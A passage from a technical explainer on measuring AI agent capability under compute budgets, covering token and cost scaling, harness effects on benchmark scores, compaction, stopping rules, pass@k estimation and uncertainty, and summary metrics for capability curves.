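AISI doesn't state which variable the exponent applies to. Its chart plots tokens against human time, and its text describes compute as rising in proportion to human time, which suggests the formula above. The illustration fits better if the exponent applies to the other variable, although that still gives fewer than billions of tokens for a week of human time.

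*Think Fast* (2026) found a relationship like the reverse reading. It tested models that had to answer questions without writing out any reasoning, and estimated the length of question each model could answer, measured both in human solving time and in tokens. According to Redwood Research's post about this work, *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's o3-mini attempted each question eight times with reasoning, and the question's length in tokens was the fewest reasoning tokens used in a successful attempt. Across models, human time rose as tokens to the power 0.85, so a tenfold increase in human time went with about 15 times as many tokens.

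That exponent lies in the middle of AISI's range, but it applies to tokens. These were short questions, not agent tasks, so the result makes the reverse reading more plausible but doesn't establish it. If AISI's exponent does apply to human time, it is probably too low. The data include only tasks that some agent solved within its budget, so the long tasks that needed the most tokens are missing. Errors in the estimates of human time would also flatten the fitted line.

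An evaluator can use both readings to plan a budget. Suppose the successful run that used the fewest tokens on a typical one-hour task took two million. An eight-hour task would need about 9 million tokens with an exponent of 0.7 on human time, 16 million with an exponent of 1.0, and 39 million with an exponent of 0.7 on tokens. A cautious evaluator would budget well above 39 million, because these estimates are for the successful run that uses the fewest tokens and AISI describes the variation around the trend as significant.

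### Longer tasks and higher spending

If an agent used 39 million tokens on the eight-hour task, only part of the increase over the one-hour task would be inference scaling as Redwood Research uses the term. Redwood Research separates that part from the effect of the larger task by stating the agent's cost as a fraction of what a person would cost.

Redwood Research expects an agent's costs to rise in proportion to task length at first, as a person's do, until returns worsen and each further gain takes disproportionately more compute. For example, an agent in some domain might need eight times the compute to complete tasks twice as long. The invented figures below apply that ratio to every task beyond four hours and assume a person is paid $100 an hour.

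| Task length | Person's cost | Agent's cost | Agent's share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $100 | $5 | 5% |
| 4 hours | $400 | $20 | 5% |
| 8 hours | $800 | $160 | 20% |
| 16 hours | $1,600 | $1,280 | 80% |
| 32 hours | $3,200 | $10,240 | 320% |

Up to four hours, the agent does more work at the same relative cost. Beyond that, each hour of human work it replaces costs more, and at 32 hours a person is cheaper. This second pattern is inference scaling, and it can't continue for long before the agent is no longer worth using. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 followed the first pattern, but its graphs also use invented data, so this is an informed guess.

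The exponent from the previous calculation also affects how the agent's cost, as a fraction of human cost, changes with task length. If tokens rise in proportion to human time and the price per token stays the same, that fraction is constant. If a task ten times as long needs 15 times the tokens, the fraction rises by 50%.

Evaluators could also set each task's budget at the same share of its human cost, say 20%. With a fixed cap, that share varies widely. At $100 an hour, a $10 cap is the full human cost of a six-minute task but only 1% of the human cost of a ten-hour task. METR notes that a fixed budget for every task and an average budget divided according to difficulty describe different things, so their results don't belong on the same curve. The proportional method also requires good estimates of human time, which are expensive to collect.

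### What runs cost, and what a success costs

In the March 2026 study by AISI and Irregular, AISI's cyber runs averaged about $10, and all cost less than $60. Irregular's average cost per run was under $1 on easier tasks and up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, though a few harder tasks approached $100. For The Last Ones, a long simulated attack that AISI runs with up to 100 million tokens, McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of about $80 per run.

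Irregular also proposed a way to judge whether such spending is worthwhile:

cost per success = total cost of all runs / number of successes

Suppose an evaluator runs a model once on each of 20 tasks. At $2 a run, the model solves three tasks (15%) for a total of $40, or $13.33 per success. At $8 a run, it solves four (20%) for $160, or $40 per success. The smaller budget is three times better by cost per success, but the evaluator needs the larger one to find out that the model can solve the fourth task.

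The $8 might also pay for four of the cheaper runs. Whether that is better depends on why the cheap runs fail. If each run had an independent 15% chance of solving each task, four attempts per task would solve about 48% of them. If the model always solves the same three tasks and never the others, repeating the runs adds nothing. The pooled figure is the same in both cases. METR describes cost-of-pass, a measure by Erol and colleagues that avoids this problem by dividing the cost of an attempt by the chance of success on one particular task.

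AISI expects cost per success to be high at very small budgets, where almost nothing succeeds, then fall, then rise again as more money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. Its results on difficult tasks followed this pattern. AISI suggests that finding the budget where cost per success is lowest can help evaluators estimate capability as fully as possible without overspending.

That advice suits a buyer better than someone looking for the limit of a model's capability. Take the approximate rule for AISI's cyber tasks, in which every doubling of the budget adds b percentage points, and assume that every run uses its whole budget. Cost per success is then lowest at the budget where

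S(B) = b / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 · b

If the success rate rises five percentage points with each doubling of the budget, compute per success is lowest at the budget where that rate is only 7.2%. Sixteen times that budget would bring the rate to about 27%. In practice, runs usually stop when they succeed, so the minimum falls at a slightly larger budget, but the success rate keeps rising beyond it.

The best budget for a buyer also depends on what a solution is worth, so it may not be the one with the lowest cost per success. METR describes a metric that subtracts the cost of using an agent from the value of its results and uses the budget that maximizes the difference. If a solved task is worth V dollars in the 20-task example, a $2 run is worth 0.15V − 2 on average and an $8 run 0.20V − 8, so the larger budget is better whenever V exceeds $120. An attacker who could earn $10,000 from a break-in would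 therefore choose the $8 run, even at $40 per success.

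## Setting the rules of each run

After choosing the budgets, an evaluator still has to write the rest of the protocol. Any of its rules can limit the agent's score even when the agent has tokens left.

McFadyen and colleagues built their protocol in Inspect, AISI's open-source software for running evaluations. The defaults described on its *ReAct Agent* documentation page suit short tasks, so the researchers changed the ones that would have ended long runs early.

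| Rule | Inspect's default | McFadyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per run | 1 | Up to 999 |
| After a wrong answer | The run ends | The scaffold invites another attempt |
| When the transcript gets too long | The run ends | A summary replaces the earlier turns at 130,000 tokens |

### Scaffold and tools

The study's simple loop follows a common design called ReAct. AISI recommends this design as the baseline for judging more complex scaffolds, and warns that it is surprisingly hard to beat across varied tasks. On TerminalBench, SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath, the models could run shell commands and Python code. On Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench they had no tools, so those results show how the models perform without a search engine or a calculator.

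The choice of scaffold can change a score greatly. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by ARC Prize, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. Its score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, a minimal interface that is the same for every developer's model. Between actions, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The same model's best score was 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

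| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The two best scores come from different effort settings. At high effort, the model scores 54.8% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the other. Higher spending doesn't explain the gap, because the Standard runs cost more at every setting. An evaluator who saw only the Standard scores could conclude that performance levels off in the sixties, since the last two increases in effort add just 4.5 and 3.4 points.

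OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the likely cause in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in a harness that suits its models, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra support the same explanation.

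Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated example, which compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize now reports scores from both. It uses the Standard harness to compare developers on equal terms and the Provider Adapter to measure a model with the features its developer built for it. For a dangerous capability, the Provider Adapter result is usually more relevant, because a determined user will not choose the weaker setup.

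### Reasoning effort and compaction

McFadyen and colleagues ran every model at a high effort setting. They limited reasoning to 16,000 tokens per call, the level at which earlier research had found that accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam peaked. Because this limit stayed fixed while the total budget grew, their curves measure the benefit of more turns, not of longer reasoning within a turn. Both benefits can depend on the scaffold. For Astra, going from low to maximum effort added 45 points in the Standard harness but less than one in the Provider Adapter, where there was almost no room to improve.

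Compaction matters once a transcript approaches the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. An agent that adds 5,300 tokens to its transcript on every turn fills a 200,000-token window after 37 turns. By then it has used about 3.7 million tokens, most of them on rereading the transcript. Under Inspect's default, the run ends there even if the budget is 50 million tokens.

Compaction lets a run continue past the limit of the context window and makes later turns use fewer tokens. If the scaffold replaces the transcript with a 10,000-token summary whenever it passes 130,000 tokens, a budget of ten million tokens lasts roughly 130 turns. Without compaction, it would last 60, even with an unlimited context window.

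The drawback of summarizing the transcript is that the model can no longer see anything the summary leaves out. AISI's *Compaction* describes a default prompt for summarizing the task, its current state, important discoveries and next steps. Other methods delete old tool results or the oldest messages. Inspect normally compacts at 90% of a model's context window, so a model with a larger window would reread longer transcripts and get fewer turns from the same token budget. McFadyen and colleagues avoided this by compacting at 130,000 tokens for every model, about 65% of the smallest window among them.

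Long runs may lose efficiency even with compaction. In *When Agents Slow Down*, agents lost their advantage over fresh attempts after the first few compactions. The researchers take this as a sign that managing context remains a serious problem, but they did not test the same agents without compaction, so the slowdown may have other causes.

### Submissions and feedback

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much repeated answers helped in runs with and without feedback. The table gives the gain, in percentage points, from the success rate on the first answer to the highest rate reached with repeated answers.

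| Benchmark | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | +25.2 | +9.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +16.0 | +12.7 |
| HealthBench | +15.7 | +12.7 |
| TerminalBench | +12.4 | +8.4 |
| FrontierMath | +7.5 | +5.3 |

In both columns, a run counts as correct if the model gives the right answer at any point, even if it later abandons that answer. Feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On TerminalBench, feedback may have mainly helped models improve faster. Models reached 90% of their total gain within five answers with feedback, compared with fourteen without it.

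On Humanity's Last Exam, the models could check an answer only by being told whether it was right, and being told "wrong" also lets a model rule out guesses. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions for this reason, but a model can still guess to some extent when the answer is a small whole number.

They consider feedback most realistic where a check already exists outside the test, such as running code or verifying a formal proof. A person who asks a model an unsolved chemistry question has nobody to tell them whether the answer is right, so the 9.3-point gain is the better guide for that use. SWE-Bench Pro falls between these cases because a programmer can run the project's existing tests but would not have the benchmark's own grading tests, which provided the feedback in the study.

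Repeated submissions also give a faulty grader more chances to accept a wrong answer. A small language model graded Humanity's Last Exam. McFadyen and colleagues compared a sample of its decisions with those of two stronger models and found that it had accepted one of 2,186 wrong answers. At that rate, a run with 13 wrong answers would have at most a 0.6% chance of a false success. If a model submitted 999 different wrong answers, the chance could reach 37%.

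### What ends a run

A limit of 999 answers is practically no limit, so the researchers added a guard against repetition. When a model submitted three or more answers in a row without using another tool, a separate language model checked whether they all meant the same thing. If so, the run ended. On FrontierMath, the guard also compared answers separated by calculations.

The guard ended far more runs than the token budget did. Without feedback, it stopped 92% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro, 94% on FrontierMath and all of them on HealthBench, so none of these HealthBench runs reached the ten-million-token budget. The flat HealthBench curve shows that the models ran out of new answers under this prompt, which is weaker evidence than ten million tokens of continued work would have been.

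Limits the evaluator has overlooked are more dangerous because they produce a *false plateau*, a flat stretch of the curve caused by the rules rather than the model. On SWE-Bench Pro, runs had typically used about 473,000 tokens by turn 50. Suppose an evaluator raises the token budget to 30 million but leaves a 50-turn limit in the scaffold. Most runs will stop at around half a million tokens, and the curve will be flat after that. The evaluator might conclude that sixty times more compute adds nothing, although no run came close to using it.

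Time limits can have the same effect. McFadyen and colleagues stopped any tool call after 180 seconds, and on FrontierMath the submitted program had 30 seconds to produce its answer. An agent whose approach needs a ten-minute search will fail at every token budget unless it runs the search in the background. Evaluators should log why each run stopped and how many tokens it had used, so that they can detect such cases.

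### One long run or a separate run at each cap

An evaluator who wants results at several budgets can run the agent once at the largest budget and take the results for smaller budgets from that run, as McFadyen and colleagues did. *When Agents Slow Down* did the same and, if an agent quit early, resumed it from where it had stopped.

Evaluators can instead make separate runs at each cap. This takes little extra compute if each budget is ten times the last, but it can nearly double the total if each budget is only twice the last. Separate runs give an independent estimate at each budget. When every point comes from the same five runs, one lucky early success raises the curve from that point on.

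Reading small-budget results off a long run also assumes that the agent would act the same under a smaller limit. This holds if the agent doesn't know its limit and the other rules don't depend on it. The continuation prompt and feedback messages that McFadyen and colleagues reprint don't mention a budget, so their models probably didn't know their limit. Their small-budget results should therefore be accurate for agents that don't know when they will be cut off.

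Telling an agent its limit may improve its performance. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested web-search agents with a limit on the number of calls to each tool. Some agents received an update on their remaining calls after every step. The results below are for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online.

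| Calls allowed per tool | Not told the budget | Told the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.3% | 12.8% |
| 30 | 10.5% | |
| 100 | 12.6% | 14.6% |

With 100 searches available, the agents that did not know their budget made only 14 on average. They stopped because they thought they had a good enough answer or were stuck, which can also produce a false plateau. The differences are small, and both scores at 100 calls have an uncertainty of 1.2 points. But the update raised the average score for all three models that Liu and colleagues tested on all three search benchmarks. This suggests that a small-budget score read off a long run underestimates what an agent could do if it knew it had that budget. The models are old, and the limit was on tool calls, so the size of the effect may not carry over to tokens.

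Telling an agent its budget takes little work. A prompt in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) tells the agent how many tokens it may use, that only its own output counts, and that it will receive an update after every step. The agent must also state how many tokens it plans to use on the next step.

Agents may not use this information well. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading agents to predict how much more budget they would need, and found only a weak correlation, about 0.35, between an agent's general ability and its awareness of its budget. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had five million tokens to turn their skill at a task into a cheap, reusable tool, and many ran out. When the researchers let those runs continue, some agents improved substantially, but most still fell short of what the underlying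 model could do directly. The researchers conclude that managing a budget is itself a capability.

An evaluator can check the assumption by running a sample of tasks at one small cap, telling the agent the limit, and comparing the result with the score read off the long runs. If the scores differ clearly, the small-budget part of the curve needs separate runs.

### One deep run or ten shallow ones

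McFadyen and colleagues compared serial and parallel compute at equal total budgets by applying smaller caps to their existing runs. The scores below are averages over six models at the largest total budget. The last column gives the total budget above which ten runs did better than one.

| Benchmark | Total budget | One run (pass@1) | Ten runs (pass@10) | Ten runs ahead from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
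| HealthBench | 10M | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5M | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10M | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5M to 10M |
| FrontierMath | 10M | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9M to 10M |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30M | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23M to 30M |

Dividing the last column by ten gives the run length at which splitting the budget into ten short runs becomes worthwhile. Below that length, the runs end before the attempts are finished. The length is about 22,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, enough for a complete attempt at a question. On SWE-Bench Pro it is 2.3 to 3 million tokens, because an agent has to explore a large program before it can fix anything.

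The HealthBench gain is less reliable than the others. The model that graded the answers often scored them far too high or far too low, and pass@10 keeps the best of ten results, so it favours errors that raise the score. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out, but that applies to averages. Suppose an answer deserves 0.30 points, the threshold for success is 0.38, and the grader's errors have a standard deviation of 0.24, as in the study's check. One attempt would pass by mistake 37% of the time, and at least one of ten would pass 99% of the time if the errors were independent. The real errors tended to cluster on the same questions, which makes the effect smaller, but the effect probably still accounts for part of the gain.

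On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget into several runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten runs than with one. This could be because newer models make better use of a long run, but they also solve more tasks on a single run and so have less left to gain. With only six models, the trend on any one benchmark could be due to chance.

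The best way to split a token budget may lie between one long run and many short ones. *When Agents Slow Down* proposes extending a run until more tokens would help no more than a fresh attempt, then starting a new one. On a shape-packing puzzle with 100 million tokens in total, this rule led to three runs. Three runs beat one long run by 264 Elo points (odds of about 4.6 to 1 of producing the better solution) and ten short runs by 355 (about 7.7 to 1). The best number of runs will differ for other tasks and agents.

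How much repeated runs help also depends on how a model's successes are spread across tasks. In this invented example, all three models have the same average success rate on a single run, and each of the ten runs gets the full budget.

| Chance of success per run | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% on every task | 20% | 89% |
| 40% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 20% | 50% |
| 100% on a fifth of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 20% | 20% |

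The first result is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Since the same average leads to three different results, an evaluator can't calculate pass@10 from a benchmark's average score and has to count successes separately for each task. If *c* of *n* runs solve a task, the standard estimate for that task is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. With two successes in ten runs, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the observed 20% into the simpler formula for independent runs gives 67%, and that method is too low on average. When k equals n, as with McFadyen and colleagues' pass@10, the estimate for each task is simply 100% if any run succeeded and 0% if none did. More than ten runs per task would give a steadier figure.

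Some users can pick out the successful run more easily than others. An attacker with ten candidate exploits can try them all and keep the one that works, but a patient with ten conflicting pieces of medical advice can't do that. Even a perfectly graded pass@10 would therefore overstate how useful the model is to the patient.

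## Calculating a capability curve from the runs

When the runs are over, the evaluator has a log of every answer the model submitted, the token count at which it came and the score it earned. The opening section described how McFadyen and colleagues build a curve for tasks that a run either passes or fails. Their full method also covers partial credit. Let sᵢ be the score that run i is finally credited with, and κᵢ the token count at which the run first earned that score. The run counts as zero before that point and as sᵢ afterwards:

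Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

The capability curve is the average over all N runs:

S(t) = (S₁(t) + S₂(t) + … + S_N(t)) / N

On a pass-or-fail task, sᵢ is 1 if any answer in the run was right and 0 if none was.

### Ten runs by hand

Suppose a model makes ten runs, each capped at 10 million tokens. Five succeed, at 0.4, 0.9, 2, 6 and 8 million tokens.

| Budget | Successes so far | Curve |
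|---|---|---|
| 0.1M | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| 1M | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| 5M | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| 10M | 5 of 10 | 50% |

The curve rises by ten percentage points at each success and is flat in between. The five failed runs stay in the denominator at every budget. An evaluator who left them out would get 40% at one million tokens and 100% at ten million. If some tasks have more runs than others, the evaluator should average within each task first, or the tasks with the most runs will have too much weight in the curve.

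On HealthBench, which gives partial credit, the formula credits a run only with its best score, and only from the point where the run reaches it. A run that scores 0.40 at 5,000 tokens and 0.45 at two million therefore counts as zero until two million, although it would have scored 0.40 if stopped at one million. This understates performance at small budgets and exaggerates the gain from larger ones, so the tiny gain the study found on HealthBench is, if anything, an overestimate. Plotting the best score so far avoids the problem and does not change results on pass-or-fail tasks.

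### Right answers that the model abandons

A run counts as correct from the point where it first produces the right answer, even if the answer later changes, so this curve can never fall as the budget grows. A model that replaces a right answer with a wrong one therefore scores the same as a model that keeps it.

Suppose the run that succeeded at 0.4 million tokens replaces its answer with a wrong one at three million and never corrects it. Suppose also that only this run and the one that succeeded at two million gave a correct first answer. Three scoring rules then give three different curves from the same ten runs.

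| A run counts as a success if | 1M | 5M | 10M |
|---|---|---|---|
| any answer so far is right | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| the latest answer is right | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| the first answer is right | 10% | 20% | 20% |

The top row suits a user who can test each answer, and the middle row suits one who has to accept the model's last answer.

McFadyen and colleagues rescored their no-feedback runs twice, counting only the first answer and then only the last. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench. They report no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept their correct answers once they reached them. This can only be true of last-answer scoring, because repeated answers without feedback had added 12.7 points to the first-answer score on that benchmark. The paper gives no figures for this check, but its findings on long and parallel runs held under the original scoring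 rule and both alternatives. In a small pilot, having a language model pick one answer from several recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

A model can also abandon a right answer before it submits anything. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, cut the written reasoning of open models at each line break and added a fixed phrase that forced an answer at that point. Their rate of "harmful overthinking" is the share of questions on which the model had the right answer at some point but ended with a wrong one:

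H = share right at any point − share right at the end

In the ten-run example, H is 50% − 40% = 10%. MM-Eureka, a model that reasons about images, was right at some point on 86.0% of the questions in one multiple-choice test and right at the end on 76.4%, so its H was 9.6%. Some of this may be luck, because forcing an answer after every line gives the model many guesses. Caldarella and colleagues reply that the rate was 24% on questions without answer options, which are harder to guess, compared with 11% on questions with them. Those questions may also have been harder in other ways, so the comparison doesn't rule luck out.

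Reading the model's reasoning gives more direct evidence. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examined 80 cases in which the open model R1-32B solved a competition mathematics problem with a small budget and failed it with a larger one. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered and dropped a correct answer. In one, it correctly counted 220 possibilities within 4,000 tokens. With 8,000 tokens, it concluded that it had overcounted and answered 198.

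If the evaluator makes separate runs at each budget and scores the final answer, the curve can fall as the budget grows. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to produce this decline. In one, the model has to count the fruits someone has, an apple and an orange, from a prompt that also contains irrelevant probability statements. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as the reasoning got longer.

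DeepSeek R1 fell much further, from 70% to 30%, when the question contained five distracting statements. But in that setup, the model chose its own reasoning length. The researchers sampled five responses to each question, ranked them by length and compared the ranks. A response may run longer because it has gone wrong, so the extra length may not have caused the error. When the researchers set the reasoning budget, R1 showed no such fall. Claude Opus 4 declined in both setups, so its results are stronger evidence that longer reasoning can cause errors.

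Gema and colleagues found no comparable decline on standard arithmetic tests, and on some of their own tasks more reasoning helped certain models. Falling curves are therefore possible but not the usual pattern. An evaluator can easily check for them by plotting the "any answer" and "latest answer" curves together. The gap between the two curves is the share of runs that gave a right answer and later replaced it with a wrong one.

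A curve that plots the best score so far can rise by luck. METR (2026) ran agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest time. Training times vary slightly between trials, so an agent that tries many changes and keeps the best time appears to make progress even if none of the changes helps. The curves for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 rose this way, but neither model's final program beat the starting point when METR timed it again. The final programs from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did beat it. When scores are noisy, evaluators should rerun the best solutions before plotting them.

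### Repeated runs are not extra tasks

A benchmark score is uncertain for two reasons. The same model may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, and a different set of tasks might have been easier or harder. More runs reduce only the first kind of uncertainty. With T tasks and R runs of each, the variance of the score is

Var(S) = V_tasks / T + V_runs / (T · R)

where V_tasks measures how much the true success rate differs from task to task, and V_runs is the average variation between runs of the same task. However large R becomes, the first term stays the same.

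On twelve FrontierMath problems, six models averaged 62.5% at ten million tokens, with ten runs per model on each problem. The successes were heavily concentrated on some problems. At one million tokens, a single run succeeded about 51% of the time. If that chance had been the same for every problem, ten runs would have solved nearly all of the problems at least once, but they solved only 65%. These figures imply that roughly half or more of the variation in success was between problems.

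The next table assumes exactly half and shows the approximate 95% margin of error for one model that scores 62.5%.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 120 | ±20 |
| 12 | 100 | 1,200 | ±19 |
| 120 | 1 | 120 | ±9 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | ±7 |

For 120 runs on twelve problems, the correct margin is ±20, but an evaluator who treated the runs as independent would report ±9. Ten times as many runs of the same problems would narrow the correct margin by only one point, while spreading the original 120 runs over 120 problems would more than halve it. An interval based only on the variation between runs, about ±6 here, is legitimate only if the result isn't meant to generalise beyond the twelve problems.

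The gain from a larger budget is just as sensitive to the choice of problems. In a set of twelve, one problem that a model goes from never solving to always solving adds 8.3 points to its score, so the average FrontierMath gain of 11.7 points equals about 1.4 such problems. Suppose that one problem in six changes this way with the larger budget. A random set of twelve would have an 11% chance of containing none of these problems, in which case the model would gain nothing, and a 13% chance of containing four or more, in which case it would gain at least 33 points.

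The usual way to get an interval for a whole curve is a two-step bootstrap:

1. Draw T tasks at random from the T in the test, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each task drawn, draw R of its runs in the same way.
3. Recalculate the whole curve from these runs.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and at each budget take the range that contains the middle 95% of the curves.

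The second step makes the interval slightly too wide, because the differences between tasks already include some chance variation between runs. With ten runs per task, the interval in the FrontierMath example is about one point too wide. Twelve tasks is also a small sample for a bootstrap, which can only resample the tasks in the set.

The evaluator should resample whole runs, because each run contributes to the curve at every budget. To find the uncertainty of the gain from raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens, the evaluator calculates the gain within each resampled curve. Subtracting the ends of the two budgets' separate intervals gives the wrong answer. When two models have attempted the same tasks, each round of resampling should use the same draw of tasks for both, so that an unusually easy draw doesn't favour either model.

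Some charts by McFadyen and colleagues have bands showing one standard error across models. These bands measure how much the six models differ, but not how much the results would change with another twelve problems, on which all six might do better or worse together. In the regressions comparing model generations, however, the researchers grouped the errors by task for two of the three outcomes and allowed for differences between tasks in the third.

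### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can have a higher curve because it solves tasks that older models never solved, because it fails less often on tasks they sometimes solved, or because it needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues separate these with three measures:

- *Reach* is the share of tasks that the model solves in at least two independent runs. The researchers call such tasks unlocked. Requiring two successes excludes single lucky ones.
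- *Reliability* is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks the model has unlocked.
- *Efficiency* is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve an unlocked task, taken as the median of its successful runs.

The score is roughly the share of tasks the model can solve at least some of the time (reach) multiplied by its success rate on those tasks (reliability). If the score rises from 20% to 40%, the model's reach may have grown from 40% to 80% of the tasks while it still succeeds on half its runs at them. Or its reach may have stayed at 40% while its reliability rose from 50% to 100%. An attacker who can retry gains a great deal from the first change but little from the second.

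The researchers estimated how each measure changed with release date, adjusting for task difficulty. They set the oldest model's date to 0 and the newest to 1, so each coefficient is the estimated change from oldest to newest on a task of average difficulty. The table below converts the coefficients into percentage points and percentages. A star marks changes that were not statistically significant.

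| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Output tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63.1 | +60.5 | −32%* |
| Cyber tasks | +48.8 | +21.8 | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +24.8 | +14.6 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +18.8 | +22.3 | +7%* |
| HealthBench | +9.7 | +0.9* | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | +10.2 | −19% |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks, and reliability improved on five. On the cyber tasks, FrontierMath, and TerminalBench, reach improved mostly on the harder tasks. Token savings were less consistent, and the researchers conclude that progress came mainly from reach and reliability.

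Reach also depends on how many times the evaluator runs each task. A task that the model solves one time in ten has an 8% chance of counting as unlocked after five runs and a 26% chance after ten. Reach figures from two studies are comparable only if both studies used the same number of runs per task.

Efficiency is the easiest of the three to misread, because each model's figure covers only the tasks that model solved. Suppose an old model solves four easy tasks with 100,000 tokens each. A new model solves the same four with 50,000 tokens each, and four hard ones with a million each. The new model averages 525,000 tokens per solved task, so it looks about five times less efficient, although it used half as many tokens on every task both models solved.

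To check for this, McFadyen and colleagues repeated the analysis on tasks that every model had unlocked. The savings remained significant on the same four benchmarks. The estimated saving shrank from 75% to 60% on the cyber tasks and grew from 33% to 39% on TerminalBench. This check also has a weakness, because tasks that every model can solve tend to be easy. Only 27 of the 71 cyber tasks and four of the twelve FrontierMath problems had been unlocked by every model, and four was too few to repeat the analysis on FrontierMath.

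The cap also distorts measured efficiency. In the ten-run example, the median successful run uses two million tokens. Had the cap been one million, only the two fastest successes would have counted, with a median of 0.65 million. The model would have looked three times as efficient because the evaluator stopped the slower runs. Dividing total tokens by the number of successes avoids this selection effect because the total includes the failed runs. If the five failures each used their full ten million tokens, the ten runs used about 13.5 million tokens per success, compared with an average of 3.5 million for the successful runs alone.

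### Reducing the curve to one number

League tables and trend lines need a single figure for each model. Tom Cunningham's survey *Metrics of Agent Ability* (METR, July 2026) describes the main options but mostly avoids recommending one, because the right choice depends on the purpose and the shape of the curve.

The simplest measure is the score at a fixed budget, which is 30% at five million tokens in the ten-run example. But equal differences in this score may not be equally valuable. METR points out that going from 95% to 100% reliability can matter far more than going from 40% to 45%, and suggests −log₁₀(1 − p) as an alternative scale, where p is the success rate. On that scale, a success rate of 90% is 1, 99% is 2 and 99.9% is 3.

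The evaluator can instead fix the score and report the smallest budget that reaches it. The ten-run model reaches 30% at two million tokens. It never reaches 60% within the cap, so the evaluator has no budget to report for that target. This measure is good for tracking how fast the budget needed for an existing capability falls, but it can't rank models that miss the target.

The area under the curve, divided by the width of the budget range, is the average score across that range. This average depends heavily on the axis's scale and range. For the ten runs, it is 17% on a logarithmic axis from 0.1 to 10 million tokens and 33% on a linear axis from zero to 10 million, because most of the linear axis lies above one million tokens. Extending the logarithmic axis down to 10,000 tokens, where the model solves nothing, lowers the average to 12%. The area can also hide a change in ranking. Models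 C and D from the opening section average 43% and 45% if straight lines join their points, even though their ranking reverses as the budget grows. Anyone who publishes an area needs to state the range and scale, and should use it only to compare models tested over the same range.

A fourth option compares the model with people. The *expenditure horizon* is the largest amount of money at which the agent still does at least as well as a person with the same budget:

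x* = the largest x for which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

Here s_A(x) is the agent's score for x dollars and s_H(x) is the person's. On the NanoGPT speedrun, METR estimated s_H(x) from interviews with two prolific contributors. Their answers implied about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounds to $2,500. The agents' horizons ranged from zero to $3,000. The costs include the agents' experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the total in most runs, so counting only tokens would have left out most of the spending.

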